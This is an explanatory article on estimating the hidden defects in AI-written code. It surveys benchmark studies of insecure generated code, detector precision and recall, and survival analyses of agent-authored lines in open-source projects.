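# Estimating Hidden Defects in AI-Written Code Before They Cause Failures

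## What is a latent defect, and why can it not simply be counted?

A latent defect is a mistake in released software that nobody has yet triggered, found or reported. It has passed the checks made before release and can stay in the code for years, until an unusual input, a new tool or an attacker exposes it. Engineers have tried to estimate the number of latent defects in software since the 1970s. The problem matters more now because AI systems write a large share of new software, and nobody knows how many defects they leave in it or when those defects will cause trouble.

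People can count only the defects they have already found. They have to estimate the rest, and the estimates quickly go wrong if "bug" means several different things.

### Defect, failure and vulnerability

Take a subscription service that needs to know when a customer's yearly plan runs out. A programmer, or an AI model, might write this function in the programming language Python:

```python
def renewal_date(start):
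    return start.replace(year=start.year + 1)
```

The function keeps the day and the month and adds one to the year. A plan that starts on 3 May 2027 runs out on 3 May 2028, as it should. A plan that starts on 29 February 2028 would run out on 29 February 2029. That date does not exist, so Python stops with an error.

The *defect* is the missing case for leap days. It is part of the program's text from the moment someone writes the line until someone changes it. The *failure* is the error on 29 February, an event that occurs at a particular time while the program is running. If the service opened in March 2024 and always used the current date, the first failure would come almost four years later. Testing could easily miss the defect too. Because 29 February comes once in 1,461 days, 200 tests with random start dates have an 87% chance of all passing.

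Now suppose that customers can type in their own start date. Anyone who notices the defect can enter 29 February on any day of the year, as often as they like, and if the error brings down the whole service, they can keep it down. The faulty line is the same, but letting customers choose the date has made the defect a *vulnerability*, meaning a defect that an attacker can exploit.

Many writers call a defect a "fault". Hatton (2001) notes in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* that every failure results from at least one defect, but many defects never lead to a failure. An extreme case is a mistake in code that the program can never reach.

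Vulnerabilities are a small part of all defects, though how small is mostly guesswork. In a 2019 column for the computing association USENIX, Dan Geer made a rough estimate, starting from 100 billion new lines of code a year and an old rule of thumb of about 40 defects per thousand lines, which gives 4 billion new defects. Geer then supposed that 1% of these are vulnerabilities, that attackers build a working attack for one in 200 of those, and that half of the attacks ever become public. That leaves 100,000 public attacks a year. Geer likened the exercise to estimating how many planets hold intelligent life, and any of the numbers could be badly off. Still, the estimate shows how many steps lie between the mistakes in code and the incidents that people hear about.

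### Many defects, few failures

Research on this subject still relies on measurements from IBM. Ed Adams traced the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products back to the defects behind them, and sorted the defects by how often each one would cause a failure for a single user (*Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, 1984). The table below scales the averages for the nine products, as given in Cobb and Mills's *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (1990), to an imaginary program with 1,000 defects.

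| Years of use per failure, for one such defect | Defects of this kind | Failures per year from all of them | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 334 | 0.07 | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 282 | 0.18 | 2.1% |
| 500 | 187 | 0.37 | 4.4% |
| 158 | 106 | 0.67 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 52 | 1.04 | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 25 | 1.58 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.00 | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 4 | 2.53 | 30.0% |

The third column divides the number of defects by the years each takes to cause a failure, so 334 defects that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years together cause 334/5,000, or about 0.07, failures a year. The whole program fails about 8.4 times a year. Repairing the 616 defects in the top two rows would reduce that only to 8.2, while repairing just the 14 in the bottom two rows would reduce it to 3.9.

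This is why the number of defects differs from the failure rate, and why a program with many defects can hardly ever fail. The failure rate adds up how often each defect causes a failure, so a handful of defects that often cause failures can add more to it than hundreds that rarely do.

The rarest class made up between 31% and 34% of the defects in each of the nine IBM products. Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should feed a program the inputs its users will feed it, in the same proportions, and leave the rare defects alone. They calculated that this is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as writing tests to cover every path through the code. This approach serves ordinary users well, but it leaves most of the 616 rare defects in place. An attacker who knows where to look may need only an afternoon to trigger a defect that one customer would take 5,000 years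 to run into.

The figures are also limited to defects that someone found and IBM repaired. Rare defects presumably make up an even larger share of those that were never found. Later research has the same bias. According to *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026), most studies rely on data sets that consist mainly of easy-to-detect, pre-release defects.

### Exposure

Adams could observe a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use, even though his reports ran only from 1975 to 1980, because IBM had many customers. If 10,000 machines run a program for a year, the program gets 10,000 years of use, and a 5,000-year defect appears about twice. The amount of use or testing that code has had is its *exposure*, which engineers measure in running time or number of executions. Calendar time is a poor substitute because ten-year-old code that nobody has run has no exposure.

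Counting users helps only a little. Derek Jones, who published *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) on his blog, had earlier compared fault reports with installations for 14,565 programs in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Reports rose roughly as the 0.3 power of installations, so a program with ten times as many installations typically had about twice as many reports. Individual programs varied hugely from this trend, partly because many people install programs they rarely or never run.

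The kind of use matters as well as the amount. To illustrate this, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision) write many versions of a program that takes a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers kept the 48 versions that passed all 200 random test cases, then ran each on a million more. On average, a version failed 387 times, or about once in 2,600 cases. A program that fails that often will pass 200 random tests more than nine times in ten, so it is not very surprising that these versions had latent defects.

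Jones then reran some of these programs, changing only the test generator. The original scattered the radar points evenly over a square, and Jones made points near the middle more likely. The failure rate rose as much as 3.9-fold across three of the programs, even though the code and its defects were the same. A failure rate therefore always depends on both the program and how it is used, so it may not hold for different users.

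Low exposure can also be mistaken for good quality, because a module with no known defects may be free of them or may just not have been tested hard. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system in which the modules that contained almost all the defects testers found before release had almost none in operation. If some modules were simply bad, they should have had many defects both before and after release. Fenton and Neil's explanation is that testers had tested some modules thoroughly and others very little, though they had no data on testing effort to check this.

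### The hidden stock

The *hidden stock* is the number of latent defects in a body of software at a given time. It grows whenever someone adds code, including repairs. Hatton cites experiments in which one correction in seven was itself faulty. The stock shrinks when defects surface through a failure, a review, a test or an attack. It also shrinks, unnoticed, when someone deletes or rewrites code that contains defects.

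People observe only the defects that surface, and even that count is unreliable. Cobb and Mills point out that when programmers fix a failure by changing the code in five places, they record five defects. Reasonable judges also disagree on what counts as a defect. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 defects that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers repaired over the next eighteen months. When they audited a sample of 100, a human grader rejected 12 as wrong and an AI model rejected 17, but the two agreed on only six of those rejections.

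The larger difficulty is that programs with very different numbers of latent defects can have them surface at nearly the same rate. Suppose one program has 100 latent defects, each with a 10% chance of surfacing in any year, and another has 1,000, each with a 1% chance. In both, about ten defects surface in the first year. After five years the totals are roughly 41 and 49, a gap that random variation could easily hide. Yet the first program has about 59 defects left, and the second has about 951.

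Something like this seems to have happened in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, used AI models to analyse the kernel's public history and found that from 2019 to 2025, code of any given age needed repairs at a nearly constant rate. In 2026, the rate for code more than six months old roughly tripled within nine months, and the median age of a security defect at repair rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years. Old code does not deteriorate on its own, though changes around it can expose a mistake that used to be harmless, so detection must have improved. Beale thinks AI tools are the likely reason. It had not been possible to tell from the previous seven years of steady repair rates how many defects remained.

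AI authorship changes both how quickly defects enter code and how quickly they are removed. Coding agents produce code faster than people can review it, so each line gets less human reading. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that developers who stop reading generated code also stop making the judgement calls that reading it involved. Another model often does the reviewing, and it may well miss the same defects as the model that wrote the code.

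The blogger fffej likens latent defects to accidents that have happened but that nobody has yet reported, for which insurers set money aside. If the volume of code grows much faster than people's use of software, each piece of code gets less use and its defects take longer to surface. Early comparisons that find AI-written code no worse than human code could then underestimate its defects.

### Three kinds of evidence

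Since nobody can measure the stock directly, estimates have to come from the traces it leaves.

One trace is the record of past failures. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times at which failures occurred and extend it into the future. Fenton and Neil, who criticize most attempts to predict software quality, accept that these models can be accurate when there is enough failure data from representative use. The models don't help before a program is in use. They also forecast failures much better than they count defects, because a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years barely affects the curve. Their forecasts become less precise further into the future. From their 2,457 repaired defects, Paina and colleagues project a total of 5,200 to 5,900 after five years and 7,200 to 9,400 after ten.

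The overlap between finders (people, tools or AI models that look for defects) gives a more direct estimate of how many defects everyone missed. If two reviewers search the same code separately and their lists nearly match, they have probably found most of what a search like theirs can find. If the lists hardly overlap, many defects probably remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It doesn't require any failures, but it does require finders that differ. Finders with the same blind spots will agree with each other and make the estimate too low, and the overlap can't reveal a defect that none of them could notice. AI models may share blind spots in this way. Comparing defects of the same type, Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' repairs.

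Studies of AI-written code itself bear on the inflow. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 of them, from 2020 to June 2026. Researchers typically have a model write code and then check it with tests, automatic analysis or human readers, so they know which code the model wrote and can work out how often it goes wrong. But they count only the defects that their checks catch, usually before anyone has used the code in practice. For example, if Ron and colleagues had stopped after their 200 acceptance tests, they would have recorded 48 programs as correct.

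## How many defects does AI-written code contain when it is produced?

Published rates for AI-written code range from flaws in a few per cent of functions to flaws in more than half of all outputs. Much of this variation comes from how researchers choose the tasks, check the code and count the results, so no single rate describes AI-written code in general. As a rough guide, when researchers gave recent leading models tasks where security mistakes are easy to make and then attacked the resulting programs, 13% to 28% of the programs worked but were insecure.

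Most of the careful measurements concern vulnerabilities. Researchers know in advance what a given type of vulnerability looks like, but whether something is an ordinary defect depends on what somebody wanted the program to do.

The first widely cited figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), which tested GitHub's Copilot assistant on 89 programming scenarios chosen to involve known weaknesses. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident in it. Sandoval and colleagues (2022) had students write C code with or without an assistant and found only a small difference in security. The models in all three studies are long obsolete, but researchers still mostly use Pearce's design, a fixed list of tasks where known mistakes are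 likely.

### Tasks that invite a mistake

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, has run a test of this kind repeatedly since July 2025. The tasks are in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript, and each can go wrong in one of four ways:

- SQL injection: text that a user types becomes part of a database command.
- Cross-site scripting: text from one user runs as code in another user's browser.
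- Log injection: a line break in the input lets an attacker forge entries in the program's log.
- Weak cryptography: the program protects data with a method that attackers can break.

The prompts don't mention security. Veracode checks the answers with static analysis software, which examines code without running it, and reports the share of tasks completed without the flaw.

For a long time that share hardly moved. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), based on 80 tasks, gave an average of 56%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The company called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score has risen by five points or one, depending on which of the company's figures is the baseline.

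The gain is also narrow. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the July and October results for each kind of flaw. Pass rates for cryptography and SQL injection were already above 80% and stayed level, while the rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%, so most of the improvement must have come from log injection.

Static analysis flags code that resembles a known mistake, but attacking the running program gives firmer evidence. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They had 32 models attempt each of 119 functions 100 times, across five programming languages, which produced 380,800 programs. One set of tests checked whether a program did its job, and another fed it an input designed to exploit the expected mistake.

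Log injection shows how a program can work but still be insecure. When asked for a function that records a message in a log, most models write code that inserts the message unchanged. This works for ordinary messages, but if a message contains a line break followed by text formatted like a log entry, the log will include an entry for an event that never happened. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

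### What a formal proof adds

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the strongest models of the time. Their detector flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 outputs. A solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, confirmed 1,055 findings by producing a specific input that triggers each flaw. That number equals about 30% of the number of outputs.

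A typical case is a C function that reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, totals start again from zero at 4,294,967,296. The solver looks for an *n* that makes the total wrap around and finds 1,073,741,825. Storing that many numbers at four bytes each takes 4,294,967,300 bytes, which wraps to 4, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes far beyond them.

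The proof holds for this arithmetic, but the computer that runs the code may use a different kind. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, the same line calculates the size in 64 bits, and this value of *n* doesn't make it wrap. Somebody also has to be able to choose *n* to trigger the flaw. Blain and Noiseux did trigger six of seven flaws in running programs, but seven hand-picked cases can't show how many of the 1,055 matter in practice. They also founded the company that makes the detector.

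The prompts concentrated on risky operations. The detector flagged 87% of the outputs for integer arithmetic and 25% of those for cryptography, so a different mix of prompts would have produced a very different average. In a smaller trial with 50 prompts and five models, telling the models to write secure code reduced the rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

### The same functions by people and by AI

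A defect rate for AI-written code is more informative when compared with the rate for human code that does the same job. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares about 507,000 human-written Python and Java functions from public projects with versions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder generated from each function's written description. The security scanner Semgrep flagged 5.6% of the human Python functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the AI ones. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the AI ones.

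*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 C functions. The table compares code written by people with code written by the OpenAI model tested in each language. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals and average function lengths.

| Language | Author | Functions flagged | Findings per 1,000 functions | Findings per 1,000 lines |
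|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 5.6% | 90 | 7.1 |
| Python | ChatGPT | 8.0% | 140 | 20.6 |
| Java | Human | 3.0% | 53 | 3.7 |
| Java | ChatGPT | 8.2% | 134 | 15.0 |
| C | Human | 8.9% | 207 | 7.8 |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 9.4% | 172 | 11.8 |

In Python, ChatGPT's code has about 1.6 times as many findings per function as people's code, but 2.9 times as many per line, because its functions are only about half as long. In C, people's code has more findings per function but fewer per line. Neither unit is clearly right. Counting per function seems fairer when both versions are meant to do the same thing. But Improta and colleagues think the AI versions are often shorter because they leave out error handling and unusual cases, which would mean the two versions don't do quite the same thing.

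The researchers also looked for defects in general, using tools that check code against hundreds of programming rules. The tools flagged 55% of the human-written Python functions and 39% of ChatGPT's. But almost half of the warnings about human code came from one rule, against using parts of a program that its author has marked as internal. Programmers often do this on purpose, and it need not make the program behave wrongly. These percentages are therefore a poor measure of how many true defects human or ChatGPT code contains.

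All the models in this comparison are old or small. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The tools reported defects in its code for about two thirds of the tasks and security problems for about one third. These rates aren't comparable to those in the table, because the tasks came from a collection of the functions that had caused the most trouble.

### Complete applications

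Most tests of newly generated code use single functions, but people now often ask coding agents for whole programs. In BaxBench, a benchmark that Santos and colleagues describe, models write complete server applications, and those that pass their functional tests are then attacked. The attacks succeed against around half of them. A high rate is expected for larger programs because they have more places for a mistake. If an application had 20 functions, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw, it would have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

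The 2026 tests with more recent models still mix applications with smaller tasks or rely on scanners. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov, paid for by the security company Checkmarx, that ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two security benchmarks. The code worked in 83% to 95% of cases, but it both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for in only 24% to 36%. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) covers 1,050 programs by six models, mostly multi-file web applications such as online shops and dashboards. Its findings are scanner warnings that nobody confirmed by attacking each application.

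Starting from an empty project also leaves out insecure existing code, a common source of defects. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines agents that work in existing projects, where they can repeat nearby vulnerabilities in the code they add.

### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can look fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on the tasks used to test it. Two of these studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the tests by Santos and colleagues, 94% of its programs worked, including 28% that were insecure, so 66% were both working and secure. In Kabanov's tests, the best of the four models, which included Gemini, reached only 36%.

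Defect rates also vary by programming language. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026) gives pass rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Santos and colleagues found the cause of one such difference in code that checks whether a digital signature is genuine, where 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name the signing method to accept, so almost every Python program names one, whereas the insecure Go programs accept any of several methods.

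The choice of detector can affect the measured defect rate even more. Blain and Noiseux ran Semgrep, the scanner Cotroneo and colleagues used, on 250 of their own outputs. Semgrep flagged 16 of them, while their own detector flagged 162. A tenfold difference on the same code is enough to turn a rate of a few per cent into one of over half. They also ran CodeQL, another widely used scanner, on the 90 outputs with solver-confirmed flaws, and it caught none. Most of these flaws were arithmetic errors like the one above, which CodeQL's rules do not cover.

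Sometimes a detector's instructions determine how many defects it reports. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) told an AI reviewer to list no more than five problems in each of nine scripts. It listed exactly five per script, for a total of 45. That total reflects the limit and doesn't indicate how many flaws the scripts contained.

### From warnings to an estimate

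A detector can raise false alarms and it can miss real flaws. Its *precision* is the share of its warnings that are correct. Its *recall* is the share of the real flaws that it catches. With both, a count of warnings becomes an estimate:

**estimated flaws = warnings × precision ÷ recall**

Santos and colleagues cite data that allow a rough estimate of CodeQL's recall on programs written by Copilot. CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%. If the readers were right and CodeQL raised no false alarms, its recall was 18.46 ÷ 73.84, or 25%.

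Now take the 22,864 Python functions by ChatGPT that Semgrep flagged. Suppose that 80% of them really are vulnerable and that Semgrep, like CodeQL, catches a quarter of the vulnerable functions:

22,864 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 73,000

That is 26% of the functions instead of 8%. The same correction raises the human figure from 15,835 to about 51,000, or 18%.

This still leaves ChatGPT looking worse than people by the same proportion, but only because it assumes the scanner is equally good on both kinds of code. The scanner may do better on AI-written code, which is more repetitive, because scanners are good at catching mistakes that take a familiar form. If Semgrep caught 40% of the vulnerable functions by ChatGPT and 25% of the human ones, the estimate for ChatGPT would drop to about 46,000, below the human one. Cotroneo and colleagues did not measure precision or recall for either group, so their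 comparison could be wrong about the size of the gap and perhaps even its direction.

Precision is also hard to carry over from one data set to another, because it depends on how common the thing being detected is. For example, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, wanted to study AI-written code in 1,000 popular GitHub projects, where most code has no label saying who wrote it. They built a classifier to guess which files were AI-written and tested it on equal numbers of AI and human files. Its recall was 72.2% and its precision 71.6%, which together imply that it also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI.

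Suppose AI wrote 100 of a project's 1,000 files. The classifier would catch about 72 of them and wrongly label about 258 of the 900 human files as AI-written. It would therefore label 33% of the files as AI-written when the true share was 10%, and 78% of the files it labeled that way would be human. Wang and colleagues report AI shares of 25% to 45%, depending on the programming language. Some of those shares may consist largely of false alarms, though the error rate on modern code could be higher or lower because the human files in their test date from 2008 to 2010.

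Mislabelled files also make AI and human code look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues found almost the same median severity for vulnerabilities from AI and from people, 7.0 and 7.1 on a ten-point scale. The AI group contained so much human code that a real difference in severity could easily have disappeared.

### One mistake in many projects

Wang and colleagues also report that nearly identical insecure code recurs across unrelated projects, which they attribute to shared models. They don't say how many repeats they found, and the classifier's errors make it hard to know how many came from AI.

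Controlled tests make the claim more plausible. Santos and colleagues found the same unsafe way of writing to a log in code from different companies' models, and Blain and Noiseux found the same unchecked memory calculation in code from all seven models they tested. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities* uses this repetition in an attack that predicts, from an application's visible behavior, which flaws a scanner would find in its underlying code.

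Whether a model repeats the same mistake affects when defects surface as well as how many there are. If a thousand defects are copies of one mistake, they may all surface within weeks once somebody notices the pattern, while a thousand unrelated defects would probably surface over many years. Two models with equal defect rates in a benchmark could therefore produce code whose defects surface at very different times.

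### Newer models and more code

Newer models write safer code on the whole. In all seven model families that Santos and colleagues tested, the newest version produced more code that was both working and secure than the first version did. They estimate that about 31% of GPT-4o's programs worked but were insecure, compared with 10% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of OpenAI's improvement came between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Log injection stayed near the maximum in almost every model they tested. If Veracode's October gain came from better handling of that flaw, it may reflect models released after those tests.

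Some new models also make mistakes that their predecessors avoided. When asked for code that searches a text, older flagship models from three companies wrote programs that looked for the user's exact words. The newest ones write programs that treat those words as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This makes the search more flexible, but an attacker can enter a pattern that keeps the program busy almost indefinitely.

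Models that are better at programming can let more insecure code through, because people discard code that doesn't work and keep code that does. Google's flagship model produced working programs in 69% of attempts in an earlier version and 94% in a later one. The share of attempts that produced secure, working programs grew by about as much, so the share that would pass a functional test but contain a vulnerability was almost unchanged, going from 31% to 28%.

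The total number of defects also depends on how much code people produce. In Veracode's tests, the share of tasks with a flaw fell from 44% to 38% between July and October 2026. If that held for real work, a 16% rise in output would cancel the improvement, and a doubling would leave 73% more flawed pieces of code than before. Veracode estimates that AI already writes about half of the code in organisations that have adopted it. The number of hidden defects this adds depends on what the new code replaces. If a person would otherwise have written the program, AI adds only the difference between their defect rates, but every defect is an addition if nobody would have paid a person to write it.

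## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged?

After AI-written code is merged, developers seem to change or delete it about as often as human-written code in the same project. It may need fixing more often. Two studies from 2026 put the rate at about 1.5 times that of human-written code, but the evidence is weak enough that the true difference could be small.

The evidence comes from the public histories of open-source projects. Developers save their work as *commits*, each a set of changes with an author and a date, and usually submit them to a project in a *pull request*. If the maintainers accept, they *merge* the changes into the shared version of the program. Many coding agents are listed as author or co-author in the records of the code they write, so researchers can identify this *agent-attributed code* and track it over time.

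The signatures only roughly identify which code AI wrote. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had made substantial code changes in 89% of them. Some code counted as human was also written with AI help that left no trace. Both errors, like those of Wang and colleagues' classifier, tend to hide real differences between AI-written and human-written code.

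### Ten lines of code

Suppose an agent adds ten lines to a project over several months, and researchers follow each line from the day it enters:

- Four lines change: one after 10 days to fix a bug, one after 30 days to add a feature, one after 60 days to fix another bug, and one after 120 days because someone reformats the file.
- Three lines are still unchanged after 180 days.
- Three lines joined the project later, so the study ends when they are 90 days old and still unchanged.

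Six of the ten lines never changed, which would put the share that last 180 days at 60%, but three of those six haven't been observed for 180 days yet. Leaving those three out gives 3 of 7, or 43%, but ignores the fact that they lasted at least 90 days. This problem is called *censoring*. Observation ends before the line changes, so the researchers have only a lower limit on how long it lasts.

The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard solution, uses each line for as long as it was under observation. On every day when a line changes, it calculates the share of the remaining lines that did not change, and it multiplies these shares together:

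**S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …**

Here *n* is the number of unchanged lines still under observation just before a day's changes, *d* is the number of lines that change that day, and S(t) is the estimated share of lines still unchanged after day *t*.

| Day | Lines under observation | Reason for the change | Share that did not change | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
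| 10 | 10 | Bug fix | 9/10 | 90% |
| 30 | 9 | New feature | 8/9 | 80% |
| 60 | 8 | Bug fix | 7/8 | 70% |
| 120 | 4 | Reformatting | 3/4 | 52.5% |

The estimate is 52.5%. The last change lowers it much more than the others did because only four lines were left by then. The end of such a curve is therefore its least reliable part.

Researchers compare two groups using the *hazard*, the chance that a line changes on a given day if it has remained unchanged until then. If 2 in 1,000 unchanged human lines and 3 in 1,000 unchanged AI lines change on a given day, the *hazard ratio* is 1.5. If the ratio stays constant, the share of AI lines still unchanged at any age is the human share raised to the power of the ratio. So if 80% of human lines remain unchanged for a year, about 72% of AI lines do (0.8^1.5).

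Only two of the four changes were bug fixes. The chance that a bug fix changes a line within 180 days is 20%, with 10% from the first fix and 80% × 1/8 = 10% from the second. New features add 10% and reformatting adds 70% × 1/4 = 17.5%, which brings the total to the 47.5% of lines that don't last. Statisticians call these *competing* events, because the first one to happen rules out the others. If someone replaces a faulty line while adding a feature, the defect disappears without anyone learning that it was there.

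### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked static-analysis warnings instead of lines of code. They collected 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects and ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit to identify the issues it introduced. They counted 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were *code smells*, 6.0% correctness issues and 4.7% security issues. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the project's latest revision.

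A code smell makes code harder to read or maintain, but it doesn't necessarily make the program behave wrongly. An unused variable, a common smell, can stay in the code forever without causing a failure, so nobody has much reason to remove it. A warning can also disappear because someone deleted the file, so its disappearance doesn't show that a defect surfaced. The 22.7% is therefore weak evidence about latent defects, and Liu and colleagues did not track any human-written code for comparison, so we can't tell whether it is high or low.

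Most of the correctness issues were names that the code used but never defined, a mistake that stops a Python program as soon as the line runs. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin (an AI agent that takes on whole programming tasks) added a call that used an undefined variable. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Running that line once would have exposed the defect, so presumably hardly anyone had used the function.

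The survival rate did not fall steadily with the age of the issue. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% for those three to six months old, 19.4% for those six to nine months old, and 22.8% for those older than nine months. The surviving share of a single group can only fall over time, but these rates compare four different groups at one date, and the groups came from periods with different tools, projects and kinds of warning. Issues also cluster, with about 17 for each commit that has any, so deleting a few large files can shift the rate for a whole group.

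The pattern also suggests that most removals happen early. Even among the newest issues, almost four fifths were already gone, and the rest may not bother anyone.

The tracking has errors as well. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, the label "surviving" or "gone" was right for 85% of them. The true survival rate in the full set depends on how those errors carry over. If the tracking mislabels the same share of surviving issues and the same share of gone issues as in the sample, the true rate is about 16%. If instead the same share of "surviving" labels and the same share of "gone" labels are wrong, it is about 33%.

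*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes over the same months in 806 projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 similar projects that had not. This comparison doesn't require knowing who wrote which line. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but this gain faded after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by about 42%, and both stayed up.

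The larger amount of code explains most of the extra warnings, but more code of the same quality still means more hidden defects. Code complexity rose more than the faster pace of work would explain, and complex code is harder to check.

### Changes that fix something

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, came closer to measuring defects by examining why each line changed. They followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and sorted by purpose the commits that later changed those lines. They used rules about file types and wording, and an AI model for the unclear cases.

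By the end of the study, 75.8% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines. But the agents' lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change. Xia and Miller found no clear difference after they allowed for this and compared lines only within the same project. The hazard ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 0.85 to 1.45.

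For corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier commits), the hazard ratio was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. The absolute gap is small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines.

The security scanner Semgrep also gave 1.14 times as many warnings per line for agents' code as for human code, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe warnings. As with the scanner results for newly generated code, that gap could partly reflect which mistakes the scanner can detect.

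Projects differed enormously, and Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics that might explain why. Agents' code changed about 6% faster relative to human code for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that maintainers merged without any review. A plausible reason is that defects a reviewer would have caught have to be fixed later. But the interval only just excludes no effect, the measure covers all changes and not only fixes, and the six characteristics together explain just 6% of the variation. Teams that skip review may also rewrite their code more often for other reasons.

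A bug fix can change a line that wasn't faulty, since programmers often tidy the surrounding code as they go. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tried to exclude such cases. Of the 4,505 pull requests by AI agents that they studied, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a fix that edited one of the same files. They then had an AI model, which they checked against human judgements, decide whether the fix repaired something that the original pull request had introduced. The model confirmed this for only 4.5% of the 4,505 pull requests, or about a fifth of those followed by a fix.

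Among pull requests from the same period, the rate of confirmed fixes was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The method misses fixes that took longer than 30 days or that changed only other files, so both rates are probably too low.

### Eighty-eight ways to compare

In their first study, Rahman and colleagues found that agents' code lasts longer than human code. The hazard ratio was 0.83 when every pull request counted equally, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when every line counted equally.

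*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) re-examined the same 215 projects to test how much the result depends on such choices. It varied how to track a line that moves, which files to include, whether to count lines, blocks or pull requests, and what counts as a change. Combining these and other choices gave 88 analyses, half for Devin and half for four agents that people supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

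| Code from | Lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

Code from supervised agents lasted longer in more analyses than chance would produce, mostly because of Copilot, and changed sooner in almost none.

For Devin, the result depended heavily on how the lines were weighted. A single pull request contained 42% of all the lines Devin had added, and developers had changed only 4.8% of those. The hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted equally, but 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines counted equally.

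The treatment of uncertainty mattered even more. Deleting a 1,000-line file is one decision, so its lines are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. In 22 of their analyses, Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code from all the projects together. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of these when they treated every line or block as independent. Allowing for lines in the same project changing together reduced that to three, about what chance would produce. The finding of no clear difference is also weak, because only 31 projects had both kinds of code, and comparisons within those projects could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

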